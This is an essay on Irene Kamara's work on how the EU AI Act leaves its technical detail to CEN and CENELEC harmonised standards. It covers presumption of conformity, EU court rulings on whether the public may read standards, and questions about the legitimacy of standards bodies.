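# Irene Kamara on leaving the AI Act's technical detail to CEN and CENELEC

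## How the AI Act relies on CEN and CENELEC, and what Kamara has written about it

Irene Kamara, a law scholar at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, studies what happens when EU legislation leaves its technical detail to private standards bodies. She worries mainly that standards acquire legal effects without the safeguards that normally come with law. She sees no judicial review of standards and no liability for the bodies when a product built to a bad standard proves defective, and she questions how transparent and representative the drafting is. In *Harmonised Standards & Empirically Informed Regulation*, a lecture given in Luxembourg, Kamara (2025) raised these points mainly about cybersecurity law, but she counts the AI Act among the EU digital laws that depend on technical standards.

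The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It bans a few practices and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components in regulated products, such as AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Others are high-risk because of their use, such as scoring exams, deciding on loans or choosing job applicants. The legal requirements for high-risk systems, known as essential requirements, include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

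These duties are broad. Under Article 10, training data must be "sufficiently representative", and under Article 15 a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. An engineer cannot test a product against either phrase without further detail. The EU usually supplies this detail through harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. EU law recognises three private, non-profit organisations as writers of European standards: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk AI.

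### From legal duty to presumption of conformity

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, so a company that sells such software will have to meet the Act's essential requirements. Whether it can rely on a standard to meet them depends on a procedure that began before the Act became law.

In May 2023 the European Commission adopted a standardisation request, a formal decision that asks European standardisation organisations to write standards. The Commission says the request covers ten areas. Eight concern the AI system: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are the provider's quality management system and the method of assessing conformity. The Commission sets the deadline and the requirements for the content, but the organisations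 may refuse a request. CEN and CENELEC accepted this one, and Kamara describes acceptance as creating a binding obligation. Since a 2022 change to the EU's standardisation regulation, only the representatives of national standardisation bodies may decide to accept a request or adopt the finished standard.

Drafting then falls to JTC 21, the joint technical committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standardisation body. Commission officials attend the plenary and working-group meetings as observers and counsellors. They neither draft nor vote, but they do influence the work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which covers JTC 21, reported that the Commission had reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and listed the improvements it needed before it could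 support a presumption of conformity. The drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. Outsiders see little of such exchanges because standards projects are confidential while they are under way. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, as reported in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

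The committee does not always write a new standard, because CEN and CENELEC can adopt international ones. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit, but often they do not. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard that helps organisations manage their AI. The Commission found that its goals and definitions were not aligned with the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new European standard instead. Kamara makes the same point using the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as her example. The drafters of international standards may know of a regional law and even mention it in an annex, she writes, but they do not aim to cover its requirements.

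A mature draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone from a member country can comment through their national standards body. The members then normally hold a formal vote. The Commission checks the adopted standard against its request and the Act. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the Act's articles. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. It does not publish the text there, which remains under copyright and for sale. This arrangement has since come before the EU courts.

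Publishing the reference gives the standard its legal effect. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to the cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that it meets the essential requirements the standard covers. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since a public authority that doubts the system must disprove its conformity. The presumption is limited to the requirements the standard covers, so if the recruitment company follows a cited standard on logging, its system is not presumed to meet the requirements on training data quality.

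The company may ignore the standard, but it must then show by its own means that the software meets the essential requirements. In that case, Annex IV of the Act, which sets out the technical documentation, requires a detailed description of the solutions the provider has adopted. So the company would have to decide what "sufficiently representative" means for the applicants its customers receive, choose a way to measure it, write down its reasons and be ready to defend them to an authority that may disagree.

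The recruitment company would not, however, need an outside assessor, because providers of recruitment systems check their own conformity whether or not they use a standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that, among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. Under Article 43, a provider of a biometric system that has not applied harmonised standards must go to such a body. The recruitment company's reasons for using the standard are mostly cost and legal risk. Those may still be strong reasons, especially for a small firm without lawyers, and Kamara asked her audience whether standards are really voluntary.

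### When the Commission may write the rules itself

The Act contains a fallback. Under *Article 41 Common Specifications*, the Commission may adopt technical rules of its own, called common specifications, if it has requested a harmonised standard and one of these things has happened:

- no European standardisation organisation accepted the request;
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline;
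- the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns;
- the standards do not comply with the request.

Even then the Commission may act only if the Official Journal carries no reference to a standard covering the same requirements and none is likely to appear within a reasonable period. It must also consult the Act's advisory forum and obtain the opinion of a committee of member states.

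Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. They are somewhat harder to depart from, since a provider that does so must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. They are meant to be temporary, and the Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

The condition about the Official Journal limits when the Commission can fall back on common specifications. If the Commission cited a standard on data quality there and later concluded that it protected job applicants poorly, it would have to withdraw the reference before Article 41 let it adopt common specifications on the same subject. The fundamental rights ground is therefore most useful before citation, while the Commission is still deciding whether to accept what CEN and CENELEC have produced.

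Lateness is the ground for Commission intervention that has arisen in practice. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline in April 2025, but the Commission did not step in, and in July 2026 the EU's legislators still listed common specifications among the forms of support that were delayed. Whether a missing standard will arrive "within a reasonable period" is a matter of judgement, and the two organisations have kept giving new dates.

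### Where the standards stand in December 2026

Only one standard has completed the whole process: EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have. Its public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and at the end of July CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication as the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

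EN 18286 helps the recruitment company comply with Article 17, which covers a provider's procedures, documentation and control over the system's life cycle. But the company could follow the standard fully and still have no presumption that its software treats applicants fairly or that a recruiter can effectively oversee it. The wording of Article 40 is a further complication, because it ties the presumption for high-risk systems to Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, while Article 17 is in Section 3. The legislators evidently expect the presumption to extend to quality management, since their 2026 amendment to Article 40 refers to a presumption covering both sections, but they left the original sentence unchanged.

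The standards that deal with the system itself are all unfinished. At the end of 2025, JTC 21 planned to open the enquiry on logging, transparency and human oversight on 23 January 2026, and the one on accuracy and robustness on 11 February. The work on datasets had not produced a working draft, and the group was asking for more contributions. By July 2026, a data sheet on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, listed logging, transparency and human oversight as three separate drafts, alongside drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and bias. In October, every requested standard except EN 18286 was still under development, according to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

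The deadlines have moved more than once. The Commission revised its request in June 2025, after the April 2025 deadline had passed. Official sources disagree about the new date. The European Parliament gives August 2025, while JTC 21 slides in a Council of the EU document list August 2026. CEN and CENELEC met the earlier date for none of the standards and the later date for only one. Commission representatives have attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

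In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional package" under which a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could be published directly after a positive enquiry, without the separate formal vote. The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. That quarter is nearly over, and most of them look unlikely to meet the target. Having a smaller drafting group and one vote fewer also gives people outside the core of the committee less opportunity to change a text.

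The AI Act's high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking their start to the availability of standards and other support tools, but the legislators chose fixed dates instead. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its recitals include late standards and the slow creation of national authorities among the reasons for the postponement.

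The recruitment company thus gets sixteen more months to comply. It may get much longer, since the duties will apply to a system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The delay also postpones the Act's protection for the job applicants whose CVs the software sorts. CEN and CENELEC have no formal say over when an EU law takes effect, but their timetable helped determine when these duties will apply, which is perhaps the plainest sign so far of how much the Act depends on them.

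### Kamara's work on standards

Kamara came to the subject through data protection. In 2016 she began doctoral research at Tilburg on the role and limits of technical standards in EU law. In 2017 she published an article on co-regulation, in which the legislator sets the aims and private parties write the detailed rules under public oversight. She completed her thesis in 2021, then published a case note in 2022 and an article on cybersecurity standards in 2024. Her book *Standardizing Personal Data Protection*, which grew out of the doctoral project, was published by Oxford University Press in April 2025, and she gave the Luxembourg lecture that November.

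*Standards, certificates, registration*, a chapter apparently also by Kamara, deals directly with the AI Act's provisions on standards. It covers Articles 40, 41 and 44 to 49 and came out in May 2026 in a commentary from Hart Publishing.

Most of her published argument concerns other laws, and some parts apply to AI better than others. Her points about cybersecurity apply closely, because Article 27 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which she used in Luxembourg to explain the system, creates a presumption of conformity in much the same terms as Article 40 of the AI Act. Data protection is less similar, because the General Data Protection Regulation has no such presumption and gives standards less formal weight. But data protection law exists to protect a fundamental right, which makes it more like the recruitment case than most product safety law is.

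From 2020 to 2024, Kamara was an invited member of the cybersecurity and privacy committee at NEN, the Dutch standardisation body. She has also carried out studies on standards and certification for the Commission's justice department and for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In 2021, CEN and CENELEC gave her their Standards and Innovation award in the individual researcher category.

This may partly explain why she does not argue for abandoning standards. In the lecture, Kamara drew on her book to list what standards can contribute to a law. They can define its concepts, help interpret its principles, encourage uniform application across sectors and member states, give supervisory authorities a benchmark, and turn legal requirements into controls that an auditor can check. She noted that cybersecurity has benefited from standards for decades. But she has reservations about legislators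 building them into law. She calls standards "a market instrument", made by and for market players, and describes the technical expertise in them as "far from neutral". She therefore asks for caution in doing so, with a thorough review of each standard's quality and close attention to who helps write it.

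## Whether harmonised standards are law, and who may read them

A rejected job applicant who thinks that recruitment software treated her unfairly may want to read the standard that its maker followed. She would normally have to buy it. Kamara wrote about this problem in 2022. Her argument touches four questions, which are easy to confuse:

- Is a harmonised standard part of EU law?
- Does it bind anyone?
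- Does copyright protect it?
- Must the public have free access to it?

A text may be part of EU law without binding a court, and it may remain under copyright even if everyone can read it. Kanevskaia (2024), in *Is it really all about the money?*, gives the example of ETSI, which makes its standards freely available but still holds the copyright.

### James Elliott and the damaged floor

The Court of Justice decided in October 2016 that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. The case, James Elliott, began as a contract dispute between two Irish companies. Irish Asphalt had supplied James Elliott Construction with aggregate (crushed stone for building) that contained more sulphur than a harmonised standard, EN 13242:2002, allowed. The stone damaged a building's floor. The contract required a product that complied with the national version of the standard, so the builder sued for breach.

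An Irish court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the standard. The Court can interpret only EU law, so it first had to decide whether a text written by a private body qualified, and it held that this one did. In the passages Kamara quoted in her Luxembourg lecture, the Court reasoned that only the provisions of the standard show whether a given product benefits from the presumption of conformity. The Court accepted that a private organisation had drafted the standard, but called it a "necessary implementation measure" of the directive on construction products, and said the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored that measure. The standard also had no legal effects until the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal. The AI Act works in much the same way, so a standard cited under its Article 40 would very probably count as EU law too.

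The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court in the contract dispute, so the builder gained less from the ruling than one might expect. The Irish court could decide for itself how to establish whether the stone met the contract and when the stone had to meet it. If an employer sued the recruitment company over defective software, a national court would probably have the same freedom, even if the contract mentioned a harmonised standard.

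In James Elliott, calling the standard "part of EU law" mainly meant that the Court of Justice could interpret it. Lawyers have disagreed ever since about what else the phrase means. Nine years later, Leibrock (2025) wrote that the legal status of such standards was still unclear.

### Four standards and a refusal

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org in the United States and Right to Know in Ireland, tried to establish that the legal status of harmonised standards also entitles the public to free access to them. Both campaign to make government information easier to obtain. In 2018 they asked the Commission for four CEN standards, most of them on toy safety. They relied on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right of access to documents that EU institutions hold, including those written by others.

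The Commission refused, and confirmed its refusal in January 2019. It cited CEN's copyright, relying on the regulation's exception for documents whose disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property. The exception does not apply if there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure", but the Commission found none.

The campaigners went to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, where CEN and fourteen national standardisation bodies intervened on the Commission's side. In July 2021 the court dismissed the action (T-185/19). It held that copyright is a matter of national law, which the Commission had no power to examine, so the Commission could rely on CEN's claim to copyright. It also agreed with the Commission that the drafters had made enough free and creative choices for the standards to count as original works, rejecting the campaigners'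 argument that they were mere lists of technical characteristics and methods. On the public interest, it found that the functioning of the standardisation system outweighed free access.

The judgment treats library access inconsistently, which matters to anyone who cannot afford to buy a standard. The standardisation bodies had argued that the campaigners had no reason to sue, because some libraries let people read the standards for free. The court disagreed, calling access through libraries "excessively difficult". But when it considered the public interest, it counted free access in some libraries as a reason against disclosure.

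### Kamara's criticism of the General Court

In *General Court EU*, a short case note, Kamara (2022) began with the right of access to documents. The regulation covers every document in the Commission's possession, including harmonised standards. But the exception for commercial interests expressly includes copyright, and it is hard to think of a document by a private organisation that no such interest protects. The exception therefore removes the right for almost everything the institutions did not write themselves. Kamara concluded that the court's reading left the right "without meaning" for harmonised standards.

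The weak point in this argument is the public-interest test. If courts applied that test generously, people could still obtain many private documents, even under a broad exception. The General Court had applied the test strictly, so Kamara's conclusion fairly described the 2021 judgment's effect on standards, but it is less convincing as a criticism of the regulation.

Kamara next objects to how the General Court handled James Elliott. The campaigners had argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, that people must be able to read the law freely, and that commercial interests therefore cannot block access. The court gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. It first agreed with the Commission that only the references in the Official Journal form part of EU law. Later in the judgment it wrote that the standards do "form part of EU law" but are not EU legislation, which only the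 EU's institutions can adopt. Kamara found the first answer abrupt and called the case a "missed opportunity" to examine James Elliott in depth. The court did not explain why people should have to pay to read law that is not legislation, though the category itself is defensible, since it also includes case law.

Kamara also thought that the court had described the standardisation bodies in conflicting ways. To establish that CEN had commercial interests, the court treated it as a private organisation that offers services relating to compliance. But when it assessed the harm from disclosure, it warned that a large fall in fees would endanger the production of standards, and with it the ability to show by "a uniform method" that a product complies with EU law. If uniform compliance would be impossible without standards, Kamara wrote, one could argue that the court had in effect acknowledged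 that they are binding in practice. The legal scholar Harm Schepel had already argued that standards are binding in practice because other ways of proving conformity are complex and costly.

She called the court's position "somewhat contradictory", and "somewhat" is justified because private companies often supply things people cannot do without, such as electricity. The position conflicts more seriously with another of the court's reasons for refusing access, that the standards were "not mandatory". That reason carries little weight if companies have no workable alternative.

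Kamara thought the judgment added nothing new on copyright. In the Knooble case of 2012, the Dutch Supreme Court had already held that Dutch standards remain subject to copyright and do not become law just because a law refers to them. At the end of her note, she said she expected the campaigners' appeal to lead to a landmark ruling, especially because new EU legislation, such as the proposed AI Act, was using harmonised standards more and more.

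### The appeal ruling of 2024

The campaigners won on 5 March 2024, when the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment and annulled the Commission's refusal (C-588/21 P). The Court reasoned that the rule of law requires free access to EU law for everyone in the EU, and confirmed that harmonised standards are part of that law. It stressed how much of the process the Commission controls, since the Commission requests the standards, supervises the work and helps pay for it.

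The Court also considered how the presumption of conformity affects people outside the industry. To challenge it, they must prove that the product does not comply with the standard or that the standard is inadequate, and they can do neither without reading the standard. The Court recognised that standards are in principle voluntary for manufacturers, but that proving compliance in other ways involves administrative difficulties and extra cost. It described the standards in the case as "manifestly mandatory". Because such standards can specify individuals' rights and obligations under EU law, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

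The ruling fully answered Kamara's objection about James Elliott, because the Court treated the standards themselves as EU law and drew a consequence from that status. It also confirmed her point that companies have little practical choice. The Court said less about CEN's status, since it relied on the Commission's role to explain the texts' public character. It left the exception for commercial interests as broad as before. As Kanevskaia notes, the Court did not weigh CEN's interests against the public's. It found instead that the overriding interest made the exception inapplicable. Kamara's worry therefore still applies to private documents in the Commission's files that are not part of EU law.

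The better reading seems to be that the ruling covers AI standards, even though the AI Act does not oblige any provider to follow one. A standardisation body might rely on the words "manifestly mandatory" to argue that the ruling does not cover standards companies are free to ignore. But a job applicant who challenges the presumption faces the same obstacle whether or not the recruitment company had to use the standard. Kanevskaia also expects the ruling to affect all harmonised standards, although it concerned only four documents.

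### What the ruling left undecided

The Court did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards. Advocate General Medina, who advised it on the case, had proposed that they should have no such protection, but the Court did not take up the proposal. CEN and CENELEC welcomed this in a statement issued the same day, *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), and wrote that the judgment "does not call into question" their copyright. That is accurate, but the Court did not confirm the copyright either. The campaigners' lawyers claimed that the outcome "will require a full reset of the European Standardisation System" (Euronews, 2024).

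The Court also did not say who must provide access, or in what form. Access could mean giving a document to someone who asks for it or publishing it for everyone, and it might not include permission to copy the text. The German standardisation institute, DIN, has taken a narrow view. It lets people read certain harmonised standards online but still charges for downloads and printed copies, according to *The end of the "paywall" for standards?*, an article from KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety and standardisation. Kanevskaia doubts that read-only access will satisfy Public.Resource.Org, whose American cases were about reproducing standards, and questions whether it meets the regulation's aim of "the widest possible access".

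### When a standard binds the public

A Dutch dispute about cigarettes has led to clearer rules on the binding force of standards. The EU's tobacco directive sets maximum emissions of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide, and requires laboratories to measure them using methods in standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Unlike harmonised standards, these ISO standards are compulsory, because the directive requires their use. The EU never published their text in its Official Journal.

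In 2018 Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, asked the Dutch product safety authority to ensure that filter cigarettes complied with the limits. The authority refused, and the foundation went to court. In February 2022 the Court of Justice held that ISO standards that EU legislation makes compulsory bind the public only if the Official Journal has published them (C-160/20). The court in Rotterdam then ruled that the authority could not enforce the ISO method against the foundation. It also found the method inconsistent with the directive because the ISO test does not take enough account of the fact that smokers usually cover part of the filter when they hold a cigarette, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) recounts.

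On appeal, a higher Dutch court asked whether it mattered that the foundation had been able to read the standards. The Court of Justice ruled on 21 April 2026 (C-155/24), this time treating access and binding force as separate questions. It held that public access to such standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest April 2026* (2026), the public interest in disclosure must prevail over the standardisation body's intellectual property when someone like the foundation requests the text, and the EU must bear the costs of providing access. But because the foundation had already seen the official texts, it could not use the lack of publication to demand a different measurement method, as the operative part in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-155/24, Nederlandse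 Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) confirms.

CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed this judgment as well, and correctly pointed out that the Court had again not said whether copyright exists in the standards. But a copyright is worth less to its owner if it must yield whenever a member of the public asks to read the text.

A group acting for job applicants could not rely directly on the 2026 ruling in a case under the AI Act, because that ruling concerned standards that EU law makes compulsory. The 2024 judgment is the closer precedent. But the applicants may be better placed than the foundation was to dispute the choice of test. The foundation could not avoid the ISO method, whereas the presumption of conformity under the AI Act can be challenged, so applicants who have read a standard on data quality could still argue that its tests for bias are inadequate.

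### Who pays for free access

Standardisation bodies object that free access would deprive them of the income that pays for their work. The General Court accepted this argument in 2021. Kamara agreed that sales of standards are one of their sources of income, along with membership fees and Commission funding, but thought the court had not properly justified its assessment of the risk.

Kanevskaia cites an estimate by the legal scholar Rossana Ducato that CEN earns only about 4.6% of its financing from the sale of harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC also produce many other standards, which they remain free to sell. But she adds that the national bodies sell the standards and set the prices, so any loss would fall mainly on them. The 4.6% figure is therefore of little use in estimating their losses.

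Public money could cover the gap. France and the Netherlands already buy out the rights to some national standards that their laws refer to, and Kanevskaia suggests the Commission could do something similar or provide more funding. She is more hesitant about raising membership fees. High fees help ETSI give its standards away, but they could deter the non-commercial groups that are already underrepresented in drafting.

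There is now some evidence from Germany on the actual effect. KAN reports that in the first quarter of 2026 only 3,614 of the 24,982 European standards of CEN and CENELEC, about one in seven, were harmonised. DIN offered 446 of them free of charge. Marion Winkenbach, the head of its sales arm, said that the 2024 ruling had not yet had a negative financial impact. A seller of standards has little reason to play down its losses, so this suggests that bodies like DIN can afford read-only access. But she said this was partly because the institutes limit access, and sales might well fall if everyone could download the texts. Slovenia's government now uses tax revenue to help fund the national institute, which provides harmonised standards free of charge.

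### The challenge by ISO and IEC

The Commission changed its practice after losing in 2024. On 27 September 2024 it decided to grant requests for access to standards, including some that belong to ISO and to IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. The two organisations asked the General Court to annul that decision (T-631/24). They argue that the Commission should have consulted them first and owed them fair compensation for the loss of their intellectual property. According to the notice of the action in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24* (2025), they also argue that the Commission never assessed whether there is an overriding public interest in disclosing international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones. They add that it failed to consider whether disclosure would damage the EU's international relations. The case was pending when Kamara gave her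 lecture in November 2025, and the General Court does not appear to have ruled since.

The cigarette judgment of April 2026 probably helps the Commission on the main issue. It concerned ISO's own standards, so ISO and IEC will find it hard to argue that an international text is exempt merely because of its origin. The judgment may help ISO and IEC on money, since the Court expects the EU to bear the costs of access. It does not settle whether the Commission should have consulted them.

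The outcome matters for any AI Act standard that CEN and CENELEC adopt from ISO or IEC. Once the Commission cites such a standard, the reasoning of the 2024 ruling applies to it as much as to one that JTC 21 wrote itself. If ISO and IEC won on the public interest, a job applicant might have free access to the standard on human oversight but not to the one on accuracy, only because a different organisation first drafted it. That would be hard to justify to her. The problem shrinks as JTC 21 writes more of its own standards, as it did with EN 18286, but a European standard may still refer to an international one for a definition or a test method, and a reader would need both.

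For AI, the dispute may be more about copying standards than reading them. ISO already offers read-only versions of its AI standards, according to Kanevskaia. That may be enough for an applicant who wants to check one clause. It is less useful to a researcher who wants to publish long extracts, or to the recruitment company if it wants to load the text into its compliance software. DIN's sales arm says many companies now want to feed standards into internal AI systems.

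These rulings all concern finished standards. According to the European Ombudsman, the complaint that led her to examine the AI standards relied on the rulings to argue that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the Commission and the standardisation bodies must also be open and transparent in developing them. No EU court has yet held this. But by the time the public can read a finished standard, the drafting committee has already made most of the choices that affect job applicants.

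## Legitimacy and accountability of the standardisation bodies

If a standard on training data sets a limit on bias, its drafters have decided how much unfairness job applicants must accept. A parliament or a public agency would normally make that choice. The description of Kamara's Luxembourg lecture in Tilburg University's *Harmonised standards as empirically informed regulation* refers to "quasi-regulatory functions" and questions whether the standardisation organisations have the legitimacy and accountability to perform them. Put as a chain of premises, her argument runs roughly as follows:

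- Companies sometimes have little real choice about following a standard that the law calls voluntary.
- Private bodies decide what the standard contains.
- These bodies work without the safeguards that surround public rule-making.
- Public power may therefore pass to them without matching control.

Kamara named the last point in her thesis as a risk. It depends on all the others, and they are not equally strong.

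### Fra.bo and the voluntary standard

EU law defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". In her lecture, Kamara tested that definition against Fra.bo (C-171/11), a dispute about copper pipe fittings. The manufacturer, Fra.bo, applied for certification from DVGW, a German non-profit association that wrote standards and also certified products against them. DVGW at first accepted the application, then reassessed the fittings and rejected them. In the meantime it had added a 3,000-hour test to its standard, and Fra.bo said this test had no objective justification. DVGW also refused test results from a laboratory it had not accredited.

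DVGW argued that the EU's rules on the free movement of goods did not bind a private association. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2012, although it accepted that Germany neither financed DVGW's activities nor had decisive influence over them. German law presumed that products with a DVGW certificate complied with national legislation, and no other body could certify these fittings. A company could in theory use individual experts instead, but that route had no formal procedure and was very costly. Without a certificate, the fittings were hard to sell in Germany. The Court concluded that DVGW in reality held the power to regulate entry to the market.

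Kamara uses the Fra.bo case to show that a voluntary standard can be mandatory in practice. CEN and CENELEC write standards but do not certify products. The recruitment company has more freedom than Fra.bo had, because no certifier can keep its software off the market, but it still has reasons to follow the standard, including cost, legal risk and perhaps its customers' expectations. A maker of biometric systems is closer to Fra.bo's position because it needs an outside assessor if it departs from the standards. Voluntary standards can therefore be mandatory in practice under the AI Act too, but to different degrees for different companies.

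Fra.bo also counts somewhat against the rest of Kamara's argument, because the Court held a private body to EU law. But the remedy suits a company that a strict standard has shut out of a market, while a job applicant is more likely to complain that a lenient standard has let bad software onto it.

### From co-regulation to caution

Nobody disputes that CEN and CENELEC are private. Kamara's emphasis has changed on the harder question of how far the Commission's involvement makes up for this.

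Kamara (2017), in *Co-regulation in EU personal data protection*, treated most European standards as collective self-regulation, in which a group writes rules for itself and for anyone else who accepts them. But she treated standards requested by the Commission as co-regulation, in which the Commission sets the goals, approves the work plan and may send observers, while the standardisation organisations keep their independence over the content.

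Kamara's example was a January 2015 request for standards on "privacy by design", the practice of building data protection into a product from the start. It was the first request based on the fundamental right to data protection. Kamara thought such standards could be useful because data protection law binds the customer who operates a surveillance camera but not the manufacturer, and only the manufacturer can change the camera's design. A standard could give manufacturers guidance to follow.

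Even then, Kamara thought that privacy by design was too unsettled an idea to standardise, and she warned that market-driven rules might favour the groups that helped write them. She therefore considered public oversight necessary to protect the people whose data companies process, though it should not take away the standardisation bodies' independence. She wrote that "standards are not law and cannot replace the law".

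By 2022 Kamara was criticising the General Court for passing too quickly over James Elliott. By 2025 she was speaking of "juridification", Schepel's term for the way voluntary standards acquire legal effects, and listing the safeguards that had not come with it. In 2017 she treated the Commission's seat as a non-voting observer as part of the oversight that made standardisation requests co-regulation, but in her 2025 slides she stresses that the Commission "does NOT vote" and "only observes". She had made oversight a condition from the start, so the change seems to be less a reversal than a growing doubt about whether the existing oversight was enough.

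In *European cybersecurity standardisation* (2024), an article on the Cyber Resilience Act, Kamara argues that the European system is suited to supporting cybersecurity law only if the process is inclusive and open, which requires CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to work together. She sets these conditions partly because standards now affect societal interests and fundamental rights. Her demand for openness applies fully to AI, but her demand for cooperation matters less there because CEN and CENELEC already share a committee and the Commission did not send its AI standardisation request to ETSI.

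### How much the Commission controls

The Commission gave its fullest defence of the system in February 2026, in a reply to the EU's Ombudswoman that described control before, during and after drafting. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers and counsellors in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on how they have helped different groups take part.

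The European Commission also reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025. About a dozen officials checked them against criteria such as whether a requirement leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether someone else could reproduce its tests. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fit together. Commission staff will also do the final assessment, although for other laws the Commission can use outside consultants.

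The Commission's role is considerably larger than "only observes" suggests. The Commission insists that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. In practice, it is hard to separate checking a standard against the law from interfering with its technical content, as the rewrite of the cybersecurity draft showed. For a standard on accuracy or bias, the technical content largely determines how well the law protects people.

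Kanevskaia objects that tighter Commission control can itself harm legitimacy. This is plausible, because companies and civil society groups give their time to a committee expecting to shape the outcome, and they have less reason to do so if officials can overrule them. A standard that the Commission had effectively dictated would also lack both a legislature's approval and a real consensus. The objection is a reason not to try to solve the whole problem by giving the Commission more power, but it doesn't apply to Kamara's requests for openness and better representation, which don't require that.

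### Courts and compensation

The first safeguard Kamara finds missing is judicial review. EU courts can annul acts of EU institutions, but CEN and CENELEC are not EU institutions, so nobody can ask those courts to annul a standard directly. Her point is accurate but incomplete, because there are ways around this limit.

One way to contest a standard is to challenge the Commission's decision to cite it in the Official Journal. A private person seeking annulment of that decision must at least show that it concerns her directly. A job applicant would struggle to show this, because the standard affects her only if a company follows it and its software then rejects her. She could more easily dispute the software's conformity before a national court, which can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. That may take years, and she would have to know that software had played a part in her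 rejection.

Member states and the European Parliament have an easier route, because they can lodge a formal objection to a cited standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. The applicant would have to persuade a member state or the Parliament to act for her. Still, the prospect of litigation already has some effect. The Commission told the Ombudswoman that it keeps improving its reviews to avoid legal challenges.

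The second safeguard Kamara finds missing is the liability of standardisation organisations for bad standards. The comparison with public rule-making supports her less here, because the EU can be liable for unlawful legislation only where the breach is sufficiently serious, so people harmed by a poor rule seldom get compensation from whoever made it. Liability might make drafters more careful, but it might also drive away experts from universities and charities, whose employers could not bear the risk, and leave the work to large companies. Kamara identifies the gap in her slides but does not propose how to fill it.

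### Who sits in JTC 21

She adds a third concern, "throughput legitimacy", or legitimacy that comes from the quality of the rule-making process. Standards committees are not elected as parliaments are, so their legitimacy depends more on being open and on hearing the people their rules affect. JTC 21's membership is therefore important evidence, but it is surprisingly hard to establish.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 JTC 21 members in January 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. According to Euronews, the group also found that the corporate share of experts working on AI in national standardisation bodies was 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants, and the committee's internal list shows only which national body appointed each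 expert. The group therefore had to work out the experts' employers itself, so its count is an estimate.

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry made up the majority of participants, but a year later it told the Ombudswoman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents accounted for more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission admits that it has no official statistics. The later claim rests on a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. Its results are behind a login, so outsiders cannot check how many experts answered or how the group classified them.

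The two counts may be closer than they look, because Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultancies with companies, whereas some self-employed consultants may have described themselves as independents in the questionnaire. The split is so even that moving a few people from one category to the other would change which side has the majority. Neither count supports the claim that only companies are represented on the committee, or shows that its membership is balanced.

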